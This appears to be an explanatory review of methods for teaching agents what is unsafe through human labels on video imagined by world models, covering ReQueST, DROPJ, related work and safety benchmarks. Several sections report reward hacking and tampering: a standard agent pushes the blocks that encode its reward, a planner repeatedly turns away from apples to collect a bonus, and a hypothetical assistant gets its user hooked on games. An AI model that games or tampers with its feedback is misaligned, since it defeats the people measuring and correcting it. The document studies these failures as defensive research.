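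For model predictive control, the agent imagined 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each and executed the first 50 actions of the best one before planning again. Planning was so slow that a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with the work split across 50 machines.

The score of a sequence is

score = r₁ + 0.99 × r₂ + 0.99² × r₃ + … + 0.99⁹⁹ × r₁₀₀

where rₖ is the reward at step k, including any bonus. If the agent stands beside an apple and receives the maximum of 1 at every step, the total is about 63. A bonus of 100 therefore makes eating the apple the better plan, provided that the agent can reach it soon.

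By the same arithmetic, a sequence that stays at the cliff edge for all 100 steps loses at most about 63 points, so one early bonus can outweigh it. The contractors gave danger priority over apples in their sketches, but the bonus did not preserve that priority. Taken literally, the rule would also give the bonus if the agent moved from an apple straight to the edge, because −1 is below 0.1. Rahtz and colleagues do not report falls from either cause, but a separate cost model with its own limit is meant to prevent rewards from outweighing danger in this way.

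### Fewer falls and fewer apples

For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from acting in the environment. It received the true rewards, 1 point for each apple and −1 for a fall. Larger penalties of −5 and −10 stopped it from learning the task. R2D2 eventually ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform.

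In the cliff-edge arenas, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and the trained agent made very few errors when deployed. It ate about two of the three apples on average. The task was not trivial, since an agent moving at random ate one apple and fell off the edge in about half of its episodes.

ReQueST reduced falls at most twentyfold from R2D2's 900, which leaves at least 45 during training, all of them contractors' mistakes. These falls are harmless in a game, but on a loading dock they would mean at least 45 robots going over the ledge. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they suggest paying contractors to be more careful. They also point out that recording people doing work they already do would add no new accidents.

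The falls also do not seem to have been useful, since removing the unsafe trajectories did not significantly change safety in either variant. The contractors who drew the sketches marked closeness to a hazard as dangerous, and safe recordings still show the agent getting close. This result does not depend on whether a world model can depict a fall it has never seen.

If images of the agent near the edge are enough, people might have sketched the safe recordings directly, without any imagined video. Rahtz and colleagues argue that this would probably need more data, because labels could cover only what the contractors happened to do, and that such an agent could not be evaluated without running it for real. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not test this alternative. R2D2 had no human data, so comparing against its 900 falls shows the value of the whole method, not specifically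 of labelling hypothetical behaviour.

### Why the standard agent pushed the blocks

R2D2 failed almost completely in the dangerous-blocks arenas, whose design comes from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform for studying agents that tamper with their own feedback. Reinforcement learning experiments normally assume that the reward an agent receives is always the true one. REALab drops this assumption by storing the reward as a physical property of objects that the agent can move.

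In the version that Rahtz and colleagues built, a gap of about one metre between the blocks means a reward of 0. To send a reward of 1, the environment moves one block, the *offset block*, a metre further away. If the agent bumps into that block, the signal is wrong only briefly, because the environment puts the block back in the correct place on the next step. The other block, the *base block*, stays where the agent leaves it until the episode ends. If the agent pushes the base block and widens the gap by five metres, the agent then receives about 5 extra points on every step, whereas an apple gives only 1 point, once.

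R2D2 learned to move the blocks as far apart as possible. This kept its reward high for the rest of the episode and obscured the signal from the apples, so the agent could no longer learn the intended task. R2D2 did extremely well by the reward it received but could barely do the task as measured by the apples.

The ReQueST agent's reward came from the network trained on the sketches, not from the blocks. That network gave the lowest possible score to getting close to a block, so the agent earned nothing by moving the blocks. It was the only agent that could do the task. It still touched blocks more often than it fell off cliffs, because the blocks were close to its route in the smaller arenas.

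The comparison is somewhat uneven because R2D2 received no penalty for touching a block, and the ReQueST agent could not influence its source of feedback. But preventing that influence is also the practical advantage of collecting labels before deployment. Kumar and colleagues expect that in important applications agents will be able to influence their feedback, including feedback from people. They give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy. A deployed agent cannot influence the judgments a person made about imagined clips beforehand, though this protection would weaken if the agent kept learning from its users afterwards.

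### Shimmering apples and a hacked bonus

Flaws in the imagined video often caused the ReQueST agent's failures in the cliff-edge and blocks arenas. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and some long clips degraded into a jumble of colours. These flaws affected both the contractors' sketches and the agent's planning.

The training objective may explain some of the shimmering. Suppose a pixel has the value 1 if an apple is there and 0 if not, and the two are equally likely. A model that predicts either 1 or 0 has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a model that predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The prediction that minimises the expected error is therefore a half-transparent apple, which never exists in the real arena. Rahtz and colleagues suspect the architecture. They found that the gains from more data levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, and that a model trained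 on that many still produced these artefacts.

The reward model also made mistakes. Its predictions fluctuated as apples faded, and sometimes did not rise steadily as the agent approached one. In one episode, the agent turned its back on an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues inspected the action sequences the agent had imagined and rejected, and found that some led to the apple but the reward model had not responded to it.

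The bonus then caused new failures. Sometimes the predicted reward did not reach 0.7, so the agent got no credit for a real apple. At other times the agent exploited the rule by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the predicted reward collapsed, collecting the 100 points, then looking back and doing it again. The rule detected that an apple had left the picture, which happens both when the agent eats it and when the agent turns away. A reward model that receives only one image at a time cannot distinguish the two.

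Rahtz and colleagues concluded that sketches work poorly for tasks with several stages. If each stage has its own curve, someone has to connect the curves with a rule like the bonus. If a single curve covers the whole task, the labeller has to remember everything that has happened so far.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, offer a newer solution for robot manipulation. Their labellers don't assign numbers. They mark when each subtask ends and when the robot struggles or loses progress, and a program turns these marks into a curve:

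P = (k + p) / K

Here K is the number of subtasks, k is how many the robot has completed, and p is its progress on the current one, from 0 to 1. A robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks scores 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it is inserting, the score falls to 6/9, not zero. In a test with 12 labellers and 100 trajectories, reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without revision, compared with 76% when labellers gave numerical scores directly. The new method was also faster, taking 1.5 minutes of work per minute of video instead of 2.6.

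This would help more with the apples than with the cliff. A progress curve falls when the robot gets further from completing its task, but a robot can make excellent progress while passing dangerously close to someone's hand, so safety would still need its own label.

### Could the imagined arena certify the agent?

Ideally, developers could also use the world model to check whether the agent is ready to deploy, by running the agent in it for thousands of episodes and counting the falls. Rahtz and colleagues' imagined video was good enough for people to teach the agent from, but they say that testing safety this way requires a model that stays coherent for a whole episode and closely matches the real environment, and that theirs did neither.

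They therefore inspected the parts of the system separately. They steered through the imagined arena with a keyboard while a graph displayed the predicted reward. This was informative but too slow for comparing many reward models. They also measured each reward model's error on sketches held back from training, but this error poorly predicted how well the agent performed. The clips people had sketched did not necessarily resemble the situations the agent would meet.

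In the end, Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by deploying agents in the "real" environment and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application. The count of training violations covers only the contractors, so it leaves out any falls by the agents in these trial runs. They tuned R2D2 in the game too, so the comparison between the two methods is probably still fair. But the claim that ReQueST could come close to zero accidents assumes that someone can choose the settings without such trials. They thought a carefully made set of test sketches would have been the most principled alternative, but had no time to build one for all six arenas.

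World models have improved a great deal since then. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the game Minecraft. Without practising in the game itself, the agent obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The rewards came from recorded data and nobody labelled hazards, so the study did not test safety labelling, but it shows that agents can now learn much longer tasks from imagined experience. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that when a policy trains in imagination, errors compound along the trajectories that the policy chooses. A model could therefore score well on average image quality but be wrong in the places the agent visits most.

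### Hazards without a warning zone

The apple task suited the method because twenty ordinary people could explore the arena at the same time, which may not be possible in other tasks. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with flying a helicopter, which only a few experts can do safely. Aerobatics would be harder still, because ordinary flights show little about how a helicopter behaves during a stunt, so the experts would have to record actual stunts.

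People also had plenty of nearly unsafe states to label in the arenas, which they would not have with a robot holding the porcelain cup over a stone floor. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the robot might not need such labels, because it may never try anything else if it gets enough reward for keeping its gripper closed.

That works only if the rewarded path already avoids the danger. It did not in the blocks arenas, where the blocks stood between the agent and the apples and the agent had to learn to go around them. A robot that must pass the cup from one gripper to the other has a similar problem, because it has to open a grip to finish the job.

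## Who should create the scenes, and how should people answer?

The clips people judged in the earlier experiments came from random actions or from an algorithm searching for a high score. Someone who knows the task could instead deliberately drive the imagined robot over the ledge inside the world model. This is much faster, but it limits the labels to dangers the driver thinks of. The reward model also learns something different depending on whether people answer with a class label, a preference, or a preference with a reason.

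### Queries from discarded plans

An agent that plans in a learned model imagines many action sequences and discards nearly all of them. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, turn some of these sequences into queries. In their method, MoP-RL, the labeller chooses the better of two clips.

The planner samples a batch of action sequences, predicts where each one leads and scores it with the current reward model. It then samples a new batch around the few that score highest, and repeats this several times. The batches move from nearly random behaviour to something close to the behaviour that the reward model rates highest. MoP-RL saves clips from every batch, because clips from the last one would look too similar to compare, and then picks the pairs of clips with the highest information gain. The later clips resemble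 what the agent is about to do, so the labeller can object if the reward model is wrong.

In a small maze, the MoP-RL agent reached the goal in every test after 60 queries and 30 training trajectories. PEBBLE, a preference-learning algorithm with no model of the environment, needed 200 trajectories. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 trajectories to train its dynamics model, and PEBBLE had used 150 in a warm-up phase, so the full totals are 1,030 and 350. Liu and colleagues argue that one dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences, which would spread the initial 1,000 trajectories across those users. When the agent saw the maze only as an image, MoP-RL did better even with all trajectories counted. It succeeded in 25% of tests after 2,800 trajectories, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded after either 5,300 or 8,300.

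Learning is still not safe, because the agent acts in the real environment while it learns. In the harder tasks, it also gathered its first data by seeking out unfamiliar states, which on a loading dock would include the drop beyond the ledge. The preferences came from an automatic labeller that never made a mistake. Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks to future work.

### Driving badly on purpose

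In DROPJ, a method by Kazantzidis and colleagues, a person uses the arrow keys to play the Car Racing game inside the world model, watching predicted images instead of real ones, and deliberately drives onto the grass. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied all the clips they needed, so this step took 5 minutes.

For comparison, they rebuilt ReQueST with the same world model and a human labeller. Optimising one 50-step clip took the computer 3 minutes and 14 seconds. ReQueST reached its highest return after 45 clips, or 145 minutes, but needed 75 clips, or about 242 minutes, to reach its best combination of return and safety. The labeller had to wait while the computer worked. The gap would probably widen in harder tasks, because optimisation slows down as the number of possible controls grows. Preparing clips in batches overnight could avoid some of the waiting, but the clips would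 be slightly out of date.

The human driver's clips were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.64 against 14.38 for ReQueST's. The score compares the states inside a short window that slides along the clip. For a window of two states with similarity c, it equals 1 − c², which is 0 if the states are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The score measures how much changes during a clip, so a clip of a car standing still scores close to zero.

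Kazantzidis and colleagues also checked how much the clips differed from one another by plotting their states on a two-dimensional map. The driver's clips spread across most of the map, while ReQueST's formed tighter clusters, a few of them in regions the driver never visited. They think these regions are probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise. That is reasonable if the goal is a good lap, but risky for safety, where rare situations can matter most. They also suggest a better approach, which is to start with a person's clips and then run a few rounds of optimisation to cover what the person missed. Those rounds could also target the reward model's mistakes, which the driver can't do because the reward model doesn't exist yet when the driver makes the clips.

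Arrow keys are enough to steer a car, but a robot arm needs better controls. In *RynnWorld-Teleop* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an operator's hand movements control a world model that generates video from the robot's viewpoint at more than 40 frames per second. *HapticWorld* (2026) describes a system that also predicts the torque in the robot's joints, so the operator can feel contact. Both projects collect successful demonstrations, not accidents. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), policies trained only on such imagined demonstrations had some success on all four real tasks, but less than policies trained on real demonstrations. An operator could use the same equipment to drop the porcelain cup on purpose, though a model trained mostly on careful handling might not show it breaking.

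### "Zero unsafe states"

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that every method that learned inside the world model visited no unsafe states during training. DrQ-v2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained in the game itself, spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass.

As in the earlier experiments, the count of zero excludes the world model's data. The researchers recorded that data over 600 drives in the original game, driving mostly safely but sometimes taking unsafe actions to stand in for past failures or controlled tests. At 1,000 steps per drive, that makes 600,000 steps. If 1% of them were on the grass, the true count would be 6,000, which is still far below 50,000.

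Kazantzidis and colleagues assume that the recordings already exist. That is reasonable for a company with years of logs, but not for a new robot. It is also unclear whether the unsafe driving was necessary, because the tests of DROPJ's world model varied only the number of drives.

### Labels, preferences and reasons

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested several variants of DROPJ to find out which part mattered. DROS combines the human driver's clips with ReQueST's class labels of good, neutral and unsafe. DROP replaces the labels with preferences, and DROPe also lets the labeller call two clips equal. DROPJ adds questions about safety.

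| Method | Who makes the clips | What the labeller gives | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best agent | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Algorithm | Class of each step | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 min |
| DROS | Person | Class of each step | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 min |
| DROP | Person | Preference | 7.09 | 500 | 59 min |
| DROPe | Person | Preference or "equal" | 7.36 | 500 | 62 min |
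| DROPJ | Person | Safety of each clip, then preference | 7.88 | 500 | 66 min |

Each class label is quick to give, but a 50-step clip needs 49 of them, which takes about 80 seconds. Comparing two 20-step clips takes less than a tenth of that time. With 20 minutes of answers to learn from, the agents trained on preferences earned considerably more reward than the one trained on class labels.

The imagined video may be part of the reason. A step counted as "good" if the car reached a new patch of road, but the world model barely rendered the patches, so the labeller had to infer the answer from how hard the car was accelerating and whether the next bend was getting closer. It is much easier to see which of two cars got further. However, the class-label agents also used a different reward network and planned further ahead, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference in results.

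Preferences alone had no obvious effect on safety. The reward model receives the same answer when a labeller prefers a car on the road to a car on the grass as when they prefer a fast car to a slow one. DROPJ separates the two cases by asking whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better.

The idea comes from *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), which used a small grid world with water in it. A person choosing between two moves could add a warning that at least one was deadly. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average number of deaths in training was 0.07 with Frye and Feige's method, 0.04 with warnings, and 0.02 when each warning also led to questions about other moves the agent could have made. Eight participants then trained a small real robot this way in about five minutes each.

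The format can change from one question to the next. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) learn a penalty for unsafe behaviour by choosing which state to ask about and the most informative format for the question, taking into account the burden of each format.

### How a reason changes the label

DROPJ trains its reward model with the usual loss for preferences. Let R(A) and R(B) be the total predicted rewards of two clips. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

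P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

and the loss for one query is

loss = −μ × log P(A) − (1 − μ) × log(1 − P(A))

The label μ records the person's answer. With plain preferences, it is 1 if they prefer A, 0 if they prefer B and 0.5 if they call the clips equal.

Suppose the car takes a bend neatly in clip A and barely moves in clip B. Both are safe and the labeller prefers A, so DROPJ sets μ to 0.75. The loss is lowest when P(A) is also 0.75, which happens when A's total reward is about 1.1 higher than B's. Now suppose B instead shows the car running onto the grass. The labeller marks B as unsafe and μ becomes 1. The loss now keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so training pushes B's reward down relative to A's with no fixed stopping point.

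Plain preferences would give both answers a label of 1, so DROPJ weakens the non-safety answers rather than strengthening the safety ones. This helps explain why the agent becomes slower as well as safer.

The method also discards useful information. If the labeller calls both clips unsafe, μ is 0.5, the same as for two safe clips that the labeller likes equally, so the reward model learns only that the clips are equally good. A cost model could train directly on the unsafe labels.

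### Fewer steps on the grass

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues measured the trade-off in the conference version of the work, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. With plain preferences, the car earned an average return of 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass. With justifications, the average return was 2,097 and the share of steps on the grass was zero to three decimal places. The return fell by about 13% because the car slowed down for bends. DrQ-v2, which trained on the game's true rewards, earned about 2,800.

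Kazantzidis and colleagues tested whether such differences could be due to chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equivalent, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Comparison | p-value for return | p-value for steps on grass |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST and DROS | 0.0605 | 1.0000 |
| DROS and DROPJ | 0.0002 | 0.0149 |
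| DROP and DROPJ | 0.1624 | 0.0036 |
| DROPe and DROPJ | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

The first row isolates the effect of having a person make the clips. There is only weak evidence that this improved driving and no sign that it improved safety, so the saving in computing time is much better established than any improvement in the agent. The last two rows support the claim that justifications kept the car off the grass. They may also have reduced the return, but this is less certain because the difference is clear against DROPe but not against DROP.

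The safety comparison between DROS and DROPJ is less fair than it looks. The designers fixed the class-label rewards at 10 for a good step and −1 for an unsafe one, so an agent that followed them would spend nine steps on the grass to reach one new patch of road. A harsher penalty might have narrowed the gap without justifications.

The sample is also small, with only ten test drives behind each result, so the p-values reflect variation between drives and give very little information about variation between labellers. According to *Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'* (Kazantzidis, 2025), the paper's own authors supplied the data, and they knew the purpose of each method. Like Rahtz and colleagues, they relied on trial runs in the game, in their case to choose the best agent for each method.

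### Does the label guarantee that safety comes first?

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other goals. The proof concerns the strength of the training signal, which for a single query is |P(A) − μ|, where P(A) is the model's prediction and μ is the label. When the model is undecided, P(A) is 0.5, so a safety answer, labelled 1, gives a signal of 0.5, while an answer labelled 0.75 gives 0.25.

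This is correct only while the model is fairly uncertain, because the order reverses once P(A) passes 0.875. At 0.9, for example, the safety answer has a strength of 0.1 and the ordinary one 0.15. Even a strong training signal doesn't guarantee how the car will behave in deployment, which also depends on which clips the labeller saw, how well the reward model generalises and whether the world model predicts the grass at all.

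The theorem requires only that the label for safety answers is higher than the label for ordinary ones, and that both are above 0.5. Labels of 0.9 and 0.75 meet these conditions, but in the heat map published by Kazantzidis and colleagues, a car trained with them spent 11.7% of its steps on the grass, nearly twice as many as with plain preferences. Every combination with a safety label below 1 did worse than plain preferences. DROPJ's success therefore seems to depend on giving safety answers the full label of 1, which the theorem doesn't require.

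Designers who need to prioritise safety more firmly can treat it as a constraint instead of mixing it into the reward. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) train a policy directly on human feedback to satisfy preferences within a safety constraint. They tested this method with both synthetic and real human feedback.

### Several hazards at once

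Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a harder version of the game, with potholes that slow the car and other cars it can hit. The labeller names the most serious hazard in the pair of clips, and each hazard has its own label value.

When potholes were the only hazard, lowering the ordinary label to 0.75 improved both safety and return, because the car trained with equal labels kept getting stuck. The designers could also trade off one hazard against the other. When they reduced the pothole label from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Reducing the grass label had the opposite effect.

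The recipe worked less well once other cars were on the road. Lowering the ordinary label reduced collisions but increased contact with grass and potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the ordinary preferences had been helping to keep the car safe, because the labeller disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't reached it yet. Such clips count as safe because they end before the crash, so asking only whether anything unsafe happened in a short clip misses some dangers the labeller can foresee.

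The hazards also affected one another. When the designers reduced the label for collisions, the car hit more potholes because other cars knocked it into them. The extra complexity also meant more work for the user, who made 60 imagined drives instead of 10 and answered 1,500 queries at about 9 seconds each, which is nearly four hours.

### A poor world model and a repainted road

DROPJ worked surprisingly well even with a bad world model. When Kazantzidis and colleagues trained the model on 25 drives instead of 600, it could barely draw a bend, but the car still got round real ones. Return and safety fell only slightly, and by less than they did with plain preferences. With 10 drives, planning failed and the car could hardly drive.

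They attribute this to the reward model, which had learned the general goal of staying on the road. Frequent replanning probably helped too. The car received a real image every four steps, so errors in the imagined future had little time to build up. A robot that has to commit to a long movement would have less protection from these errors. The version with obstacles also needed more drives.

The researchers then changed the game after training. On a narrower road, the car trained with justifications tried above all else to stay on the road, while the one trained with plain preferences couldn't stay on it. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass reduced performance only slightly, but changing both reduced it sharply. The reward model had most likely learned that grey is good and green is bad. A dock robot that learned to recognise the ledge by its yellow line could fail in the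 same way after someone repaints the floor.

Reasons might help with this problem if the reward model used more of their content. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. (2026) trained reward models to base each preference on the reason the person gave, so that incidental features mattered less. These models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions changed.

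### Wrong answers and skipped clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues call a query critical if at least one of its clips is unsafe. They first corrupted 60% of the answers to non-critical queries. The agents trained on plain preferences did much worse, while DROPJ lost only a little return and stayed almost entirely off the grass. DROPJ was less affected because, with its labels, a mistake about two safe clips can only move μ between 0.25 and 0.75.

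Wrong answers to critical queries did far more damage. DROPJ's safety held up somewhat at error rates up to 10% but collapsed beyond about 15%. A rough calculation shows why the margin is narrow. If the labeller gets a quarter of the safety answers backwards, the average label for similar pairs falls from 1 to 0.75, so a safety answer carries no more weight than an ordinary preference. In practice, the method failed at a lower error rate than this.

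These errors were random, so correct answers to similar clips could partly compensate for them. But a person who consistently misjudges one kind of clip would teach the reward model the wrong boundary. In a mild example of this, a second labeller marked most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, where the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The agent trained on the second labeller's answers still never touched the grass and earned about the same return, but it drove close to the edge slightly more often.

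Among the queries that both labellers answered, they disagreed on 2% of the critical ones and 23% of the others. But these figures leave out the hardest clips. Of 600 queries, both labellers skipped 172 because the video contained obvious errors or the case was ambiguous, and one of them skipped another 38. An automatic check might catch some careless mistakes by prompting the labeller to look again when their answer contradicts several reward models. In a preliminary test, it easily found clear-cut errors, but it needs an initial set of correct answers.

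Skipping a distorted clip protects the reward model, but it also discards evidence that the world model is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using that evidence to repair the world model, by asking people which of two clips is more realistic and training the model to make the chosen clip more probable. The wording matters because a labeller who is asked which clip is better may choose one where the imagined agent passes through a wall to reach its goal faster, and training on that choice would reinforce the error.

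Comparisons are an inefficient way to teach a world model physics. With an automatic labeller, training one from scratch took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues concentrated on the parts of a maze where the model was most uncertain, 1,600 comparisons raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. They aim only at errors that anyone would notice, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls. The labeller would probably not notice if a clip showed the dock robot braking slightly too well on wet steel.

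## Can people recognise danger in a synthetic scene?

In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang were training a neural network to recognise handwritten characters, using a program that synthesised images near the boundary between two characters for people to label. People could not do this reliably, because many of the images showed a meaningless hybrid that nobody would write. Baum and Lang called their paper *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*, where "oracle" means whoever answers the queries.

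A query is informative when the network is unsure of the answer, but people often can't answer such queries either. Suppose a network is learning to tell a 3 from an 8. It learns little from an image that it already rates as 99% likely to be an 8, so the program looks for one that it rates at 50%. Some of these images are badly written digits that a person can still read. But a program that can set every pixel freely will more often find a smudge that has a few strokes of each digit and no correct label, because there are vastly more smudges than digits.

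Safety queries have an advantage over digit queries because a robot can stand halfway between the middle of the dock and the ledge, while no real digit lies halfway between a 3 and an 8. A query near the boundary of an unsafe region can therefore be readable, as long as the program searches only among scenes that could occur. ReQueST's realism setting is meant to keep the search to such scenes.

Rahtz and colleagues let the program adjust only the agent's actions, so the world model generated every frame and the program could not set pixels directly. The clips could still be hard to interpret, because a search for extreme predicted rewards favours unusual actions, and world models tend to be worst at generating scenes that were rare in their training data. The scale for the reward sketches had no height for "cannot tell". A height of 0 meant that no apple was in view, so a frame too blurred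 to show anything scores the same as a clear view of empty floor. If the blur hides a cliff edge, the reward model learns that the edge is neutral. Letting labellers skip such clips, as DROPJ does, avoids this error.

The labellers' working conditions matter too. Rahtz and colleagues report that interface lag gave their contractors mild motion sickness during one round of feedback. A queasy person can easily miss a hazard that is visible for only a few frames.

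### Agreement about generated scenes

Video generators now produce much clearer pictures, and several recent safety benchmarks rely on people to judge them. These benchmarks use fixed sets of questions to test AI models, rather than to train a reward model, but their designers also had to decide which human labels to trust.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) started with injury reports from American emergency departments. A language model turned the reports into short scenarios, and a video model turned the scenarios into clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. Five people answered questions about each clip, including whether there was a realistic risk of injury, which injury was most likely, and what was the last moment a robot could have prevented it.

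The researchers removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. They also required 60% consensus among the raters and a standard deviation below one second in the raters' answers about the last moment to intervene. This left 287 clips.

The consensus rule is weaker than it sounds. It presumably requires at least three of the five raters to agree, which always happens on a yes-or-no question. On a question with four options, raters guessing at random would still meet it about 41% of the time.

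The timing rule is much stricter. If five people put the last chance to intervene at 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.8 and 4.0 seconds, the standard deviation is about 0.4 seconds and the clip is kept. Answers of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 seconds have a standard deviation of roughly 2 seconds, so the clip is removed. The rule probably removes slow hazards, such as a toddler wandering towards an open medicine cabinet, more often than sudden ones, such as a glass tipping over, because answers are more likely to be that far apart when danger builds up gradually.

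*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,632 test tasks built from generated video. Each task pairs an instruction to a robot with either one frame or a short series of frames. The answer includes one of up to six responses, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or calling a human. An AI model first rejected frames in which blur or an obstruction hid a key object. Human experts and a second AI model then separately checked the reference answers for 1,697 examples, and both approved 1,545. The experts re-examined the other 152, left 16 unchanged, corrected 71 and removed 65.

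One correction involved a hot pan whose reference answer mentioned a blue flame beneath it, although the flame was not visible in the picture. This problem is specific to generated scenes. The reference answers began as part of the video's script, and a video model does not always show everything in its script. Labels taken straight from the script would therefore include hazards that nobody could see.

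Three new experts then chose a response for 320 examples without seeing the reference answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), was 0.84 for single frames and 0.81 for series of frames. Their majority vote matched the reference answer in 94.0% of cases with single frames and 91.7% of cases with series. They agreed most about requests that the robot should refuse, and least about when it should ask for more information.

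Some of this agreement may come from reading the instruction rather than looking at the picture, because people can recognise a request to hurt someone from the text alone. When Cui and colleagues gave the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol only the text, it got 32.3% of the single-frame tasks completely right, compared with 50.3% with both text and picture and 13.2% with only the picture.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with labels computed from simulator data. The benchmark puts a simulated robot arm in 97 situations where the most direct way to do the task is dangerous, such as moving a coffee can that is propping up a bottle. A program reads positions, contacts and speeds from the simulator and decides whether the arm violated the safety requirement. People watched video of 240 rollouts and judged the same thing without seeing the program's verdicts.

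The published precision of 95.81% and recall of 98.77% correspond to 160 violations flagged by both the people and the program, 7 flagged only by the program and 2 flagged only by the people. Both judged the remaining 71 rollouts safe. Luo and colleagues score the program against the human verdicts, but they warn that these verdicts may contain errors, because brief contacts, small clearances and subtle changes in geometry can be hard to see in a video. Some of the 7 may therefore be real violations that people missed. If all 7 are real, people missed a violation in 9% of the 78 rollouts they called safe.

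The reviewers also had an easier job than someone labelling clips for a reward model. They knew the safety requirement for each clip before watching it, so they knew where to look. A person watching a dock robot for anything that might be dangerous isn't told what to look for.

All these figures measure whether people agree with one another, with a reference answer or with a program, not whether they would judge the real event the same way. Testing that would require matched pairs, for example a filmed near miss on the dock and a generated copy of it, with different people judging each. A generated clip might seem less alarming because it looks like a game, or more alarming because people expect a test clip to contain a hazard. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

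### What happens to the disputed scenes

Discarding scenes that people disagree about raises measured agreement, even if nobody's judgement has improved. Suppose two labellers agree on 98% of 80 clear clips and 60% of 20 hard ones. Their overall agreement is about 90%. If the researchers remove 15 of the hard clips, it rises to about 96%.

Benchmark designers have a good reason to leave out disputed clips, because they can't grade an answer if people don't agree on the right one. But a reward model or cost model has to separate safe from unsafe behaviour, and the disputed clips probably lie close to that boundary. The deployed robot will still encounter these situations, and without those clips in training, its behaviour there will depend on how the network happens to generalise from easier ones.

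The gap can be large, as the many skipped queries in DROPJ show. Making people answer those queries would not be a good solution, because wrong answers about unsafe clips do the most damage.

It would help to record why a labeller skipped a clip. If the picture is unreadable, the world model is at fault and the clip should be discarded. If the picture is clear but people disagree about whether it shows danger, a cost model can train on the share who said "unsafe", so that three votes out of five become a target of 0.6 instead of 1 or 0. A more cautious designer could count every disputed clip as unsafe, which would make the robot slower.

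### Dangers that a picture does not show

Some dangers can't be seen even in sharp video. A gripper resting on someone's arm looks much like one pressing hard enough to bruise it. A hot pan may look the same as a cold one.

Weight is also hard to see. In another part of their benchmark, Jindal and colleagues told AI models about a robot's limits, such as a maximum lift of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects it could handle in a generated image. Human raters first had to confirm that the image contained at least one object that broke the limit, and the researchers kept only the 164 cases with at least 80% consensus. A closed cardboard box might weigh 2 kilograms or 25, so raters are unlikely to agree about it. The remaining images presumably show objects whose weight is obvious and leave out the boxes a robot is most likely to misjudge.

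Harm can also come after the clip ends. In the simulations of Luo and colleagues, an orange can roll off its plate after the robot releases it, and a bottle can fall from the edge of a shelf. They therefore keep the simulation running for five seconds after the arm completes its task, although this would still be too short to reveal a slow leak. The clips that contractors sketched for Rahtz and colleagues were 50 frames long, less than a second of game time. That is long enough to show an agent approaching a cliff, but too short to show an object that takes a few seconds to topple.

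People could see tampering in the dangerous-blocks arenas only because the designers had turned the reward signal into a pair of red blocks. If an agent altered a log file or a sensor reading instead, the video would look the same. Rahtz and colleagues think that guarding against tampering that people cannot recognise will require progress in scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise systems they could not judge unaided.

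For force, weight and heat, the obvious remedy is to display the missing quantity next to the video. Physics simulators already calculate forces, and some calculate more. For example, OopsieVerse, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues mention, tracks mechanical, thermal and fluid damage to objects. A learned video model gives no value for force or temperature unless it was trained to predict one, as HapticWorld was for the torque in a robot's joints.

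### When the simulator can write the label

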